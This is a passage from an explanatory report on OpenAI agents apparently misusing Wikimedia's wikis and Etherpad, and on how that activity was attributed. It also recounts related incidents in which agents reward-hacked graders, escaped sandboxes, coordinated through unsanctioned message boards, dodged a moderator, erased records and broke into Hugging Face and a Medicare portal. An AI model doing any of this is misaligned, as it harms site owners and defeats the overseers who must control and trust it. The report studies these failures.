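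### How headlines described the outage

Several news outlets reported a firmer link between OpenAI's agents and the outage than the evidence supports. The Turkish newspaper Sabah went furthest, eleven days after Wikimedia's statement. The headline of its article, *Wikipedia’yı çökerten gizem çözüldü* (2026), said that the mystery of what had crashed Wikipedia was solved, and that "out of control" OpenAI agents had locked up the servers. The summary said that Wikimedia had blamed the agents for a major system outage, and that millions of requests and unauthorised edits had brought down the infrastructure. Wikipedia did not crash in May, and Wikimedia did not say that the agents caused the outage or suggest that the edits were related to it.

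Smaller changes of wording also affected how certain the link appeared. Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (2026) kept Wikimedia's doubt. Dunya News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents 'tied to data service disruption'* (2026) was almost identical but dropped "possibly". Engadget's headline for Holt's story was that Wikimedia "links OpenAI agents to an outage". This is defensible, because Wikimedia did raise the possibility of a link, but someone who read only the headline could easily think the link was established.

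The Reuters story in Business Standard was inconsistent about the agents' role in the outage. Its headline and opening sentence called them only "possibly tied" to the disruption, but further down it said they seemed to have triggered it. It also listed the outage among the things Wikimedia could "confirm", although Wikimedia had confirmed only that it had found agent activity. Greig, writing for The Record on the day of the statement, kept to "potentially contributing" and linked the words "partial outage" to the engineers' postmortem.

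## The wiki edits and the attempts on Etherpad

Wikimedia can document the agents' edits much better than their part in the outage, because a wiki stores every change that anyone saves.

### The sandbox edits

Almost all the edits were tests in wiki sandboxes, pages where newcomers learn how to make a heading or a link. Editors or automated programs clear these pages regularly, but otherwise a sandbox works like any other page. Saved edits go online at once, and the wiki records the time, the account and the exact change. General readers could see the text but have no reason to look there.

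Wikimedia published its list of the edits as a data file dated 4 October 2026, the day before the statement. Greig linked to the file, but neither his story nor the other press reports on the statement give the number of edits, their dates or the wikis where they were made. Anyone can use the list to look up an edit and judge it, unless an administrator has since hidden it. Outsiders have no such way to inspect the queries that may have contributed to the outage.

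A test edit shows an agent whether it can write to a site. The agents may also have been following Wikipedia's help pages, which language models learn from and which tell newcomers to practise in the sandbox. However, Wikimedia requires community approval for bots, and nobody had sought it for these. Test edits can also come before heavier use. According to Willison, agents posted "test link" edits on the sandbox page of another wiki on 11 May, 13 days before they began posting collections of links on DseWiki. Wikimedia reported no such follow-up on its own wikis, apart from the few edits to the citation tool. The agents may have found easier places to write, or they may have needed only a test.

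Some press accounts made the edits sound more secret or less successful than they were. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* described the edited sites as "non-public wikis", but the sandboxes the agents edited are part of Wikimedia's ordinary public wikis. Wikimedia also runs a few wikis that only authorised people can read. An agent would have had to get past a login to edit one of those, and Wikimedia reported nothing of the kind. TechSpot may have confused a wiki sandbox with a sandbox in computer security, which is an isolated environment for running software. It also wrote that the outage prompted the investigation, whereas Wikimedia said it began investigating after reports of agents misusing other websites.

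Wikimedia said that the agents' edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers", according to the fuller quotation in Bot Mutiny. The agents did publish the edits, but on pages that few people read. Greig wrote that OpenAI's agents had made edits to Wikipedia pages "that were not published", which gives the impression that they tried to change encyclopedia articles and something stopped them. The mistake is easy to make because some language editions of Wikipedia hold newcomers' edits to articles for review. Wikimedia also referred to "Wikimedia wikis", which include Wikidata, Commons and many others as well as Wikipedia.

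*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) is more accurate in describing sandboxed areas "not visible to users", although any user who opens a sandbox can see its contents.

### The edits to a citation tool

Wikipedia articles need references, which are tedious to type by hand. With a typical citation tool, an editor pastes in the web address of a source, such as a health department's report on cancer rates. The tool's server fetches the page, looks for the title, author, publisher and date, and formats them as a reference. The editor checks the result and adds it to the article.

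To do this, the tool has to open pages on other people's websites at a stranger's request. That makes it attractive to an agent with limited web access. Suppose a developer lets an agent connect to Wikimedia's sites but not to the health department's. The agent cannot open the report directly, but it can ask the citation tool to fetch it. The agent then connects only to Wikimedia, and Wikimedia's server requests the page from the health department. If the tool returns enough of the page, the agent has got around the restriction. The tool could also help an agent whose developer doesn't restrict its access, if the health department has blocked requests from OpenAI's addresses but not from Wikimedia's.

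A few of the agents' edits changed a citation tool's settings. Wikimedia called these edits "potentially malicious" and believes they were meant to make the tool work better as a proxy. An ordinary citation tool returns only a few details about a source, not the source itself, so an agent that wanted the figures in the report would have a reason to change how the tool worked.

The choice of target supports this inference, because an agent that was only practising editing had no need to change a tool's settings. Wikimedia also found agents trying to use Etherpad as a proxy, so the citation edits were not its only evidence that agents were looking for one. The reports that prompted its investigation described agents trying to use other services for unrelated purposes.

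A more innocent possible explanation for at least some of the edits is that the agents were trying to fix a citation tool. These tools often misread websites, for example by taking a newspaper's name for the author's, and a volunteer who wants to fix this may need to change the tool's settings. An agent with the task of producing a correct reference could do the same. To distinguish such repairs from use of the tool as a proxy, Wikimedia would need to know which pages the agent requested and what it did with the results. A repaired tool should produce a reference, which the agent would probably have put in an article or an answer. If the agent instead took the contents of a page that it could not open directly, it was using the tool as a proxy. Wikimedia may have had this evidence, but the passages of its statement that the press quoted give only its conclusion.

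It is also unclear whether the edits worked. Wikimedia described the attempts on Etherpad as unsuccessful, but the press accounts quote no similar statement about the citation tool, only a description of what the edits "were intended" to do. The finding that nobody compromised Wikimedia's systems does not settle the question, because security teams usually call a system compromised when someone gains access or control that its owner had not granted. A citation tool that fetches a page for an agent is still doing roughly what it was built to do, so agents could have obtained some pages through it without compromising it in that sense.

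A proxy could cause problems for other people even if it did no damage to Wikimedia's servers. The website at the other end would receive unwanted requests from Wikimedia, and its owner might block them, unable to easily tell that an AI company's agent was behind them. Volunteers could then no longer use the tool to cite that website.

### The attempts on Etherpad

An Etherpad page usually needs no account, so an agent that has the address can write there without breaking in.

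Wikimedia said that agents made "some unsuccessful attempts to compromise" its Etherpad and also tried and failed to use it as a proxy. Muncaster treats these as a single activity, in which the agents tried to compromise Etherpad to fetch data from other websites. That reading is reasonable, but Wikimedia's wording also allows for separate attempts with different aims, such as gaining control of the server for some other purpose. Januschewsky says several agents took part but gives no number.

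Unlike a citation tool, a shared notepad has no obvious need to fetch pages from other websites, so an agent trying to use one as a proxy would probably have to make the software do something its makers had not intended. This may be why Wikimedia wrote of attempts to "compromise" Etherpad but not the citation tool. It would also make the Etherpad attempts, though they failed, more serious conduct than the edits to the citation tool. Those edits used a feature that Wikimedia had left open to editors, while an attempt to compromise a server is hard to explain as clumsy use of an ordinary feature.

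### The agents' notes and the search for coordination

Other agents, which Wikimedia thinks OpenAI "likely" operated too, used Etherpad for its normal purpose, taking notes about their tasks. Such notes are useful to an agent because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the results of early steps may drop out of its input. Files the agent saves in its own test environment may also disappear when its run ends. In either case, the agent can still open a note saved on an outside website.

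The same note can also serve as a message. If one agent lists the sources it has checked, another agent with the same task can read the list and skip them. If the first has found a way around a restriction, every agent that reads the note can use it. Agents had already done something similar on other sites. Fortune reported that the agents with the question about Iowa cancer statistics traded more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Etherpad is a similar service, so Wikimedia had an obvious reason to look for coordination there. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) also connects the finding on the notes with these earlier cases.

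Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate. It said of the notes that "this did not appear to turn into coordination", which leaves open whether any of the notes were meant for other agents. TechSpot also got this wrong when it wrote that the agents had apparently abused the wiki pages to fetch data "or attempt to coordinate with one another".

Showing that agents did not coordinate is harder than showing that they did. A reply from a second agent on the same page would be clear evidence of coordination, and so would a list of results that several agents had added to. But an agent that only reads a note leaves no mark on the page. Wikimedia would have to look for its visit in the server logs, which website operators often keep for only a few months. If agents wrote some of the notes in May, the records of who read them may have been gone by the time Wikimedia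 investigated. Still, the agents wrote to one another openly on the text-sharing sites, and Wikimedia would probably have noticed similar exchanges on its own Etherpad.

### The harm found and the harm feared

Some people on LinkedIn and in online comments called the episode a horror for Wikimedia. Januschewsky disagreed, arguing that the damage was in effort and cost. Wikimedia's findings support his view, though its statement was equally concerned with what agents had done and what they might do next.

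| | Harm that Wikimedia found | Harm that Wikimedia feared |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the wikis | Test edits and a few changes to a tool's settings, none on pages that general readers see | Misleading edits on a large scale |
| Systems and data | Failed attempts on Etherpad, with no evidence of a compromise | Agents that find and use security flaws |
| People's time | A difficult investigation | More activity for volunteers and security teams to detect and undo |

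Volunteers probably lost little time to these edits. Sandboxes need regular clearing anyway, and the edits had evidently not caused enough trouble to prompt an investigation by themselves. The staff had more to do, partly because they had to pick out a small number of edits from all those that people and approved bots make. The press reports give no figure for the hours or the cost.

Wikimedia's findings support the fear that agents will exploit a security flaw, because agents had already tried to compromise Etherpad, one of its tools. Their failure is some evidence of how well Etherpad withstood those attempts, but much weaker evidence about Wikimedia's other software or about more capable agents. Jamie Beckland, chief product officer at the software company APIContext, argued in Muncaster's article that the findings point to a "serious failure of safety controls". The small amount of harm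 is compatible with his view, because Etherpad held up and the agents happened to make their test edits where few people would see them, neither of which shows that OpenAI's controls worked.

There is less evidence of misleading edits. Nobody has reported that any of the agents tried to deceive Wikipedia's readers, and most of what they did looks like a search for data or for somewhere to write. But an agent could damage an article without intending to deceive anyone, for example by testing an edit on the wrong page or by storing its notes in an article because it had found no better place.

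Agents can also edit very quickly. Willison recounts that they made about 13,000 edits to the dormant DseWiki in a week. On the English Wikipedia, where many volunteers watch recent changes, editors would probably notice a burst like that within minutes and stop it. Misleading edits could stay much longer on Wikimedia's wikis in small languages with only a handful of active editors.

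## How the activity was traced to OpenAI

Wikimedia had to infer who operated the agents from the traces they left on its servers, because a wiki's edit history does not show who ran the software behind an account. Any kind of trace can suggest the wrong operator.

### What a website can see of a visitor

Every request to a server includes a network address for the reply, and anyone can look up which company owns that address. On DseWiki, the German wiki where OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' activity, 98.5% of the suspected agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. But Azure rents computers to many customers, so an Azure address identifies the machine's owner, not the customer using it. The agents also used Amazon's and DigitalOcean's clouds and Tor, which conceals its users' addresses,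 according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026). That report, by researchers working with the Nightingale Collective, made the DseWiki activity public.

An address can also belong to an intermediary. In June, agents sent requests to a US Department of Education website through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found traces of these requests in the archive's public records and reported them in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by the AI research lab Transluce. The department's logs would presumably have shown the archive's address and not the agents'.

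User-agent strings are easy to fake, but a site can check some of them. OpenAI publishes a list of IP addresses for ChatGPT-User, which fetches web pages for people using ChatGPT, so a site can compare a visitor's address with the list. Even a genuine ChatGPT-User visit may only mean that a customer asked the chatbot about the page.

Some account names point to OpenAI, but they do not prove that the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents on DseWiki gave themselves 3,700 different names, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can choose such a name, and some of these agents impersonated the site's moderators. A language model may also be wrong about which company made it, since its training text can include the output of other companies' models. A hoax is still hard to believe, because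 the hoaxer would have written some 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade and had almost no audience.

The timing of edits is good evidence that a program made them, because no person makes thousands of edits in a few days, but it is weaker evidence of whose program it was. Von Arx and colleagues noticed that addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and that the agents, which had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days, abruptly stopped the next day. They concluded that OpenAI had probably found the wiki and intervened. That seems likely, but the pattern would have been the same if a test had ended.

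The content of queries and edits is usually the most informative trace. The requests to the Department of Education contained codes for the 2017–18 school year, for victims of race-based bullying and for four states. These match a question in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of web research tasks, about whether South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia or Virginia had the most school counsellors per reported victim. Cable and colleagues could therefore tell what the agents were trying to find out. They could not identify who had set the question from its content alone, because Google published the benchmark and any developer can use it.

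More than 10,000 of the requests also carried a tag that began with "oai". In the example that Cable and colleagues link to, the digits after those letters can be read as a Unix timestamp (seconds since the start of 1970) for 08:03:28 UTC on 17 June, 17 seconds before the archive saved the page. The sender probably added the tag to make each web address unique, a common way to get a fresh copy of a page instead of a stored one. If so, the letters were not meant for anyone to read, which makes them a little more credible as evidence than an account name, though any program could have written them.

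### How the clues combine

Several weak clues can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI runs one in 20 of the automated clients on a site, and that 98% of its agents use Azure but only 15% of other bots do. An Azure address then raises the probability that a client is OpenAI's from 5% to about 26%. If half of OpenAI's agents also use a peculiar phrase that only one in a thousand other bots uses, also finding the phrase raises the probability to more than 99%.

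The probability in this example is high almost entirely because the phrase is rare. If one in 20 of the other bots also used it, the probability would be only about 77%. This is a problem for phrases from a public benchmark, since agents from several companies may be working on the same questions.

### From one site to the next

After the attack on Hugging Face, Von Arx and colleagues looked for other places where agents might have been writing. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of software let a visitor save text just by opening a web address, and its suggestions included early wikis (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

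Publishing the posts let other people search for the same material elsewhere. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. Within a few hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios. Reuters reviewed the work of six investigators or groups and found that many had matched strings of data from the German wiki to other sites.

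The agents created a DseWiki page titled "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". The title combines a data source, an occupation and a degree in a form that two strangers are unlikely to invent separately. If the same string appeared on another wiki, the agents there very probably had the same task or had read the first page. Similar tactics are weaker evidence. Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. The agents had used the same Portuguese archive and looked for similarly obscure facts, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

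Even an exact match only links one group of agents to another. To link both to a company, investigators need evidence of who ran the agents on at least one of the sites. They had none for most of the sites that volunteers had found by 10 September.

The evidence can also be on a site unrelated to the target. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found agents' queries for FBI crime data in a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries into the university's log.

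Website owners can plant distinctive strings of their own in their pages. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies this method. If a site shows each visitor a different made-up word and a company's chatbot later repeats one, the owner learns which visitor's copy reached that company. This would help less with agents in internal tests, because outsiders never see their answers.

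### What Wikimedia has said about its method

According to Novaknown, Wikimedia drew on research by the outside groups METR, Transluce and "Ruby Hack". Novaknown does not explain what Ruby Hack is or what it published. Bot Mutiny's and Greig's accounts of the statement do not mention Ruby Hack, so its role remains unconfirmed.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack using transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Its report is of limited use for understanding the May outage because the agents behind that attack first gained access to the internet on 26 May, 15 days after the outage ended, according to the timeline that Von Arx and colleagues compiled. If OpenAI's agents added to the load on the query service, they were probably other agents that already had permission to read the web.

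Transluce's work is closer to what happened at Wikimedia. Its first report, on 24 September, covered attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico, according to Nolan (2026) in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. Сизов (2026) reported in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* that the agents had been searching for obscure statistics since at least March 2026 and possibly since November 2025. That period includes the outage, and Wikidata is an obvious place to look for such facts.

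None of this shows which clues Wikimedia used. The parts of its statement quoted by Bot Mutiny and Greig give its conclusion but not the addresses, names or phrases behind it. Wikimedia may have searched its wikis and Etherpad for strings from the other cases. The attempts to use its tools as proxies could have been especially helpful, because a request to a proxy must include the address of the page the agent is trying to reach, and that address may point to a known task.

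Outsiders can test part of the attribution. Wikimedia has published its list of edits, and Von Arx and colleagues have published the posts from DseWiki, so anyone can check whether the same names and phrases appear in both. Nobody outside Wikimedia can make a similar check on the API requests or the queries.

### "Confirm", "believe" and "likely"

Wikimedia did not define these words or attach probabilities to them. It also expressed doubt about who ran the agents, what they were trying to do, and what effect they had.

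| Activity | Who ran the agents | Aim or effect |
|---|---|---|
| The findings as a whole | Wikimedia confirms that it found some activity by OpenAI's agents | No single claim |
| Wiki edits | Wikimedia believes it was OpenAI | It believes the citation tool edits were "potentially malicious" |
| Attempts on Etherpad | Wikimedia believes it was OpenAI | It states plainly that agents tried to compromise the tool and failed |
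| Notes on Etherpad | "Likely" OpenAI | The notes "did not appear" to lead to coordination |
| API requests, crawling and queries | Wikimedia believes it was OpenAI | The traffic "may have contributed" to the outage |

Wikimedia can, without contradicting itself, confirm that some of the activity was OpenAI's while saying only that it believes particular pieces were. If it were 80% sure about each of ten pieces, it could be almost certain that at least one was OpenAI's, provided the ten attributions rested on different clues. If they all depended on one phrase that another company's agents also used, all ten could be wrong.

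"Likely" suggests a little less confidence than "believe", which is plausible for the notes because any company's agent might record its progress on a public notepad. Trying to turn the notepad into a proxy is more unusual, and it had more precedents among the cases already traced to OpenAI.

OpenAI had not confirmed any of these attributions by 12 October. Its earlier admission about DseWiki makes Wikimedia's conclusion more plausible because it shows that OpenAI's agents were misusing wikis in the same months, but it does not identify who made any particular edit on Wikimedia's sites.

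### What OpenAI can see and Wikimedia cannot

A developer can record every command an agent issues, every result it receives and the reasoning text it produces, while a website receives only the requests sent to it. If an agent visited 30 sites to answer a question and Wikidata was one of them, Wikimedia would have no record of the question or of the visits to the other 29 sites.

Two investigations of OpenAI's agents this summer show how much more investigators could learn with OpenAI's transcripts than from public posts alone. METR (2026) had the transcripts and could count roughly 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files they sent there, and 700 agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. The version of the report published by Redwood Research, which took no payment from OpenAI for the work, also quotes the agents' reasoning. Von Arx and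 colleagues had about 18,000 public posts but none of the reasoning, and could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested.

Wikimedia complained of the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity" because it had to search billions of page views and a great many edits for visitors who had no reason to identify themselves, and then show that they belonged to one company. OpenAI could in principle search its own records for Wikimedia's web addresses. Deckelmann requested agents that site owners could easily identify, which would remove most of Wikimedia's work.

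OpenAI's task isn't trivial either, since reviewing its records costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI can also have a record of an action without noticing it: the reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August did not explicitly mention the German wiki. But OpenAI can determine directly whose agents they were, whereas Wikimedia, even with more money, could only make better inferences.

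Asymmetric Security, the digital forensics company that researched the scraping of more than 50 organisations, found signs that the agents had sometimes used tactics to erase records, according to Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*. This would have left people outside OpenAI with even less of the evidence.

### Why activity from the spring surfaced in the autumn

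Until September, few website owners had reason to look for AI agents that left each other notes or used other people's tools as proxies. To stop a scraper in May, Wikimedia's engineers only had to recognise its requests and did not need to know who ran it.

After 4 September, findings came quickly because each group could use what earlier ones had published. Transluce began its investigation after the German wiki was discovered and published within three weeks. Asymmetric Security started only days before it released its findings on 1 October. Wikimedia's statement followed on 5 October. Much of the evidence had been on public websites since the spring, but it took a long time to find, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knew what to search for.

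The delay also made attribution harder. Wikimedia's privacy guidelines generally require it to delete or anonymise visitors' network addresses within 90 days, so an investigation that began on 4 September would have had addresses only from about 6 June, almost four weeks after the outage ended. To trace earlier activity, Wikimedia would have had to rely more on the content of edits and queries, or on other people's records. If Von Arx and colleagues are right that OpenAI found the German wiki around 21 June, a public warning at that time would have come while Wikimedia still had addresses from May.

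### Agents from other companies

Wikimedia's findings are very weak evidence that other companies' agents behaved better. Wikimedia searched mainly for OpenAI's agents, using research that had also concentrated on them, so its search would tend to miss agents that behaved differently. If another developer's agent had made a test edit in a sandbox, with an uninformative name and a rented cloud address, it would have looked like one of the many newcomers who practise there.

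Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce described some of the activity it found on government sites as "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Some of it may still be OpenAI's, and some may belong to another company or to an individual running an agent on a rented computer.

The same focus could also lead investigators to wrongly attribute activity to OpenAI. If they expect to find OpenAI, they may count a shared benchmark question or an Azure address as confirmation, even though agents from elsewhere would leave the same trace. Wikimedia could reduce both risks by searching for the behaviour itself, such as attempts to use a citation tool as a proxy, and then asking several AI companies to check the results against their logs.

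## Why OpenAI's agents strayed onto other people's websites

By 12 October OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents on Wikimedia's sites were its own, so any explanation has to come from incidents the company has admitted. OpenAI and outside researchers explain those incidents in much the same way. A developer rewards an agent for finishing a task, but the tools it is allowed to use aren't enough. The agent finishes the task through a public service instead, and nobody stops it. The evidence is strongest for the attack on Hugging Face in July, because investigators could read what the agents wrote as they worked.

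### How training can reward a detour

OpenAI trains its agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader determines which attempts at a task are rewarded. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished, an unintended shortcut can score as well as doing the task as intended. Researchers call exploiting such shortcuts reward hacking.

OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives two examples from training. One agent had to recreate software that it could test but not look inside. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the original into its answer and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that it showed a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. It found that its browser had far more control over the computer than it needed, used that control to change the time and was also rewarded.

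OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI found this afterwards by searching the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. The rise supports the view that training taught the behaviour, although the model might also have found more flaws because it was becoming more capable, without being more inclined to look for them.

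### Tasks with no permitted solution

Some tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After reasoning at length, it tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind.

Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

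The test that led to the Hugging Face attack, ExploitGym, had the same problem. It asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

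Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. This suggests that many turned to it after running out of permitted approaches. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions and automatic checks it gives its customers' agents, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It also had software that monitors chains of thought, but did not use it on the agents in these tests. According to OpenAI, the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

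An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI repaired it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

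OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. So the failure was partly due to poor communication between teams, which more monitoring would not necessarily have fixed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each of which was supposed to work alone. That evening an agent with an impossible task started a new message board in Artifactory. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. By the end of 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had joined the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

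The agents got into Hugging Face's systems by using login credentials that its users had left exposed on the internet and by exploiting flaws in the company's software. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

None of this could have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do.

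OpenAI says the agents attacked mainly because they were trying to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in finding out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Their explanation fits the evidence better, because many agents already had their flags and were confident that their tasks were impossible. If they are right, the problem is also harder to fix, because keeping a test's answers off the internet would not stop agents from investigating the grader.

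Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information, which rewards for individual tasks don't explain. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the agents got into the habit of communicating during training in which they worked in teams and had a tool for it, and then carried the habit into settings where they should have worked alone. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

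Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace soon took part. One questioned whether it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused. "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking," one wrote. "We should not."

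Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which had the right to redact non-public information from their report. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups get access entirely at the company's discretion (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand complete transcripts, which makes their account of the week of the attack fairly strong. But their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, so the claim that training taught the agents this behaviour still depends on OpenAI's own analysis.

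### DseWiki and the smaller sites

OpenAI had given the agents on DseWiki, the dormant German programming wiki, access to read the web for research tasks, so they did not have to escape from a closed environment to reach it. They first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May, as tbreak reported.

A moderator noticed the new pages on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. The agents made most of their edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, one agent saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and agents began saving backup copies under names that started with "ZZZ". According to Willison, activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Published counts range from Reuters' 15,000 edits to the researchers' 18,000 posts. eSecurity Planet explained that the higher figure includes some posts on other sites.

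The agents' messages suggest that their tasks had a time limit, and they left each other answers to save time. Von Arx and colleagues found that the agents also tried to predict which questions they would get next. There is no sign that these tasks were impossible, as many of the ExploitGym tasks probably were. The permitted tools may have been too slow. Von Arx told Reuters that it seemed "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

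Nobody has established how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggested that training might have built knowledge of it into the model. If an agent used DseWiki and scored well, training would have reinforced what it did, and later agents might have gone there without anyone telling them to. If he is right, a trick could pass from one agent to later ones without any messages between them.

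Researchers soon found smaller cases elsewhere. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links that could help other agents with their tasks. Nolan reported that other agents collected access keys that people had carelessly left online and used them to query the FBI's crime statistics. The statistics were public, and the keys only got the agents past restrictions on automated visitors.

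Most of the other known targets also held public data. Cable and colleagues found no case in their records of agents obtaining anything non-public from US and Canadian government sites. Smalley reported that most of what agents took from 55 websites was public. These agents seem to have been looking for facts that anyone could read but that a program had trouble collecting.

### The Medicare portal

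On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the site's public reporting page, without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files.

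The agent reached four Australian government systems. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it rated "critical", according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

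The Medicare case shows that a harmless task can lead to a serious intrusion. It is less surprising that some agents attacked a real company during ExploitGym, because their task was to break into software. Nothing in a request for health statistics suggests doing that. The known accounts don't include the Medicare agent's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the data it needed was missing from the public pages or just awkward to retrieve.

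### How the Wikimedia activity compares

| | Wikimedia | DseWiki | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent purpose | Collect data, find a proxy and keep notes | Share answers to research questions | Learn how a test's grader worked | Complete a health research task |
| Scale | Millions of requests, plus edits that were mostly tests | More than 15,000 edits | About 700 agents in the attack | Four government systems, including the portal |
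| Success | Crawling worked, attempts on Etherpad failed | Agents wrote and shared messages for weeks | Agents broke in but gained no marks | Agent reached non-public files |
| Coordination | None found | Extensive | Extensive | Accounts describe a single agent |

The activity on Wikimedia's sites looks most like the searches for public data on government and research websites, because most of it consisted of requests for material anyone can read.

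An incident in OpenAI's own records makes Wikimedia's interpretation of the citation tool edits more plausible. On 26 May, some agents known to be OpenAI's used exposed credentials to set up a small proxy on Hugging Face, even though they could already read web pages through controlled access.

The notes on Etherpad also fit a pattern that OpenAI describes. Unauthorised communication often began when an agent saved a note for its own later use, and other agents found it and realised they could reply. On Etherpad, the agents apparently only saved notes for themselves. That may be because Etherpad does not normally list its pages, so other agents would have been less likely to find a note there than on a wiki, which publicly lists its recent changes.

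No public evidence shows that the agents on Wikimedia's sites came from the same training runs as those in any of the other incidents. Overlapping dates don't prove that they did, because OpenAI trains and tests many groups of agents at once. The agents that set up the proxy on Hugging Face in May belonged to an unrelated project, and OpenAI has found no evidence that they had anything to do with the attack on the company in July. Von Arx and colleagues believe that the agents on DseWiki were also separate from those that attacked Hugging Face.

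OpenAI has documented one such connection. The agents that started the July message board had been trained while the earlier board existed in Artifactory. To show a similar connection for Wikimedia, OpenAI would have to match requests in Wikimedia's logs with the records of a particular run.

### Research on models that seek reward

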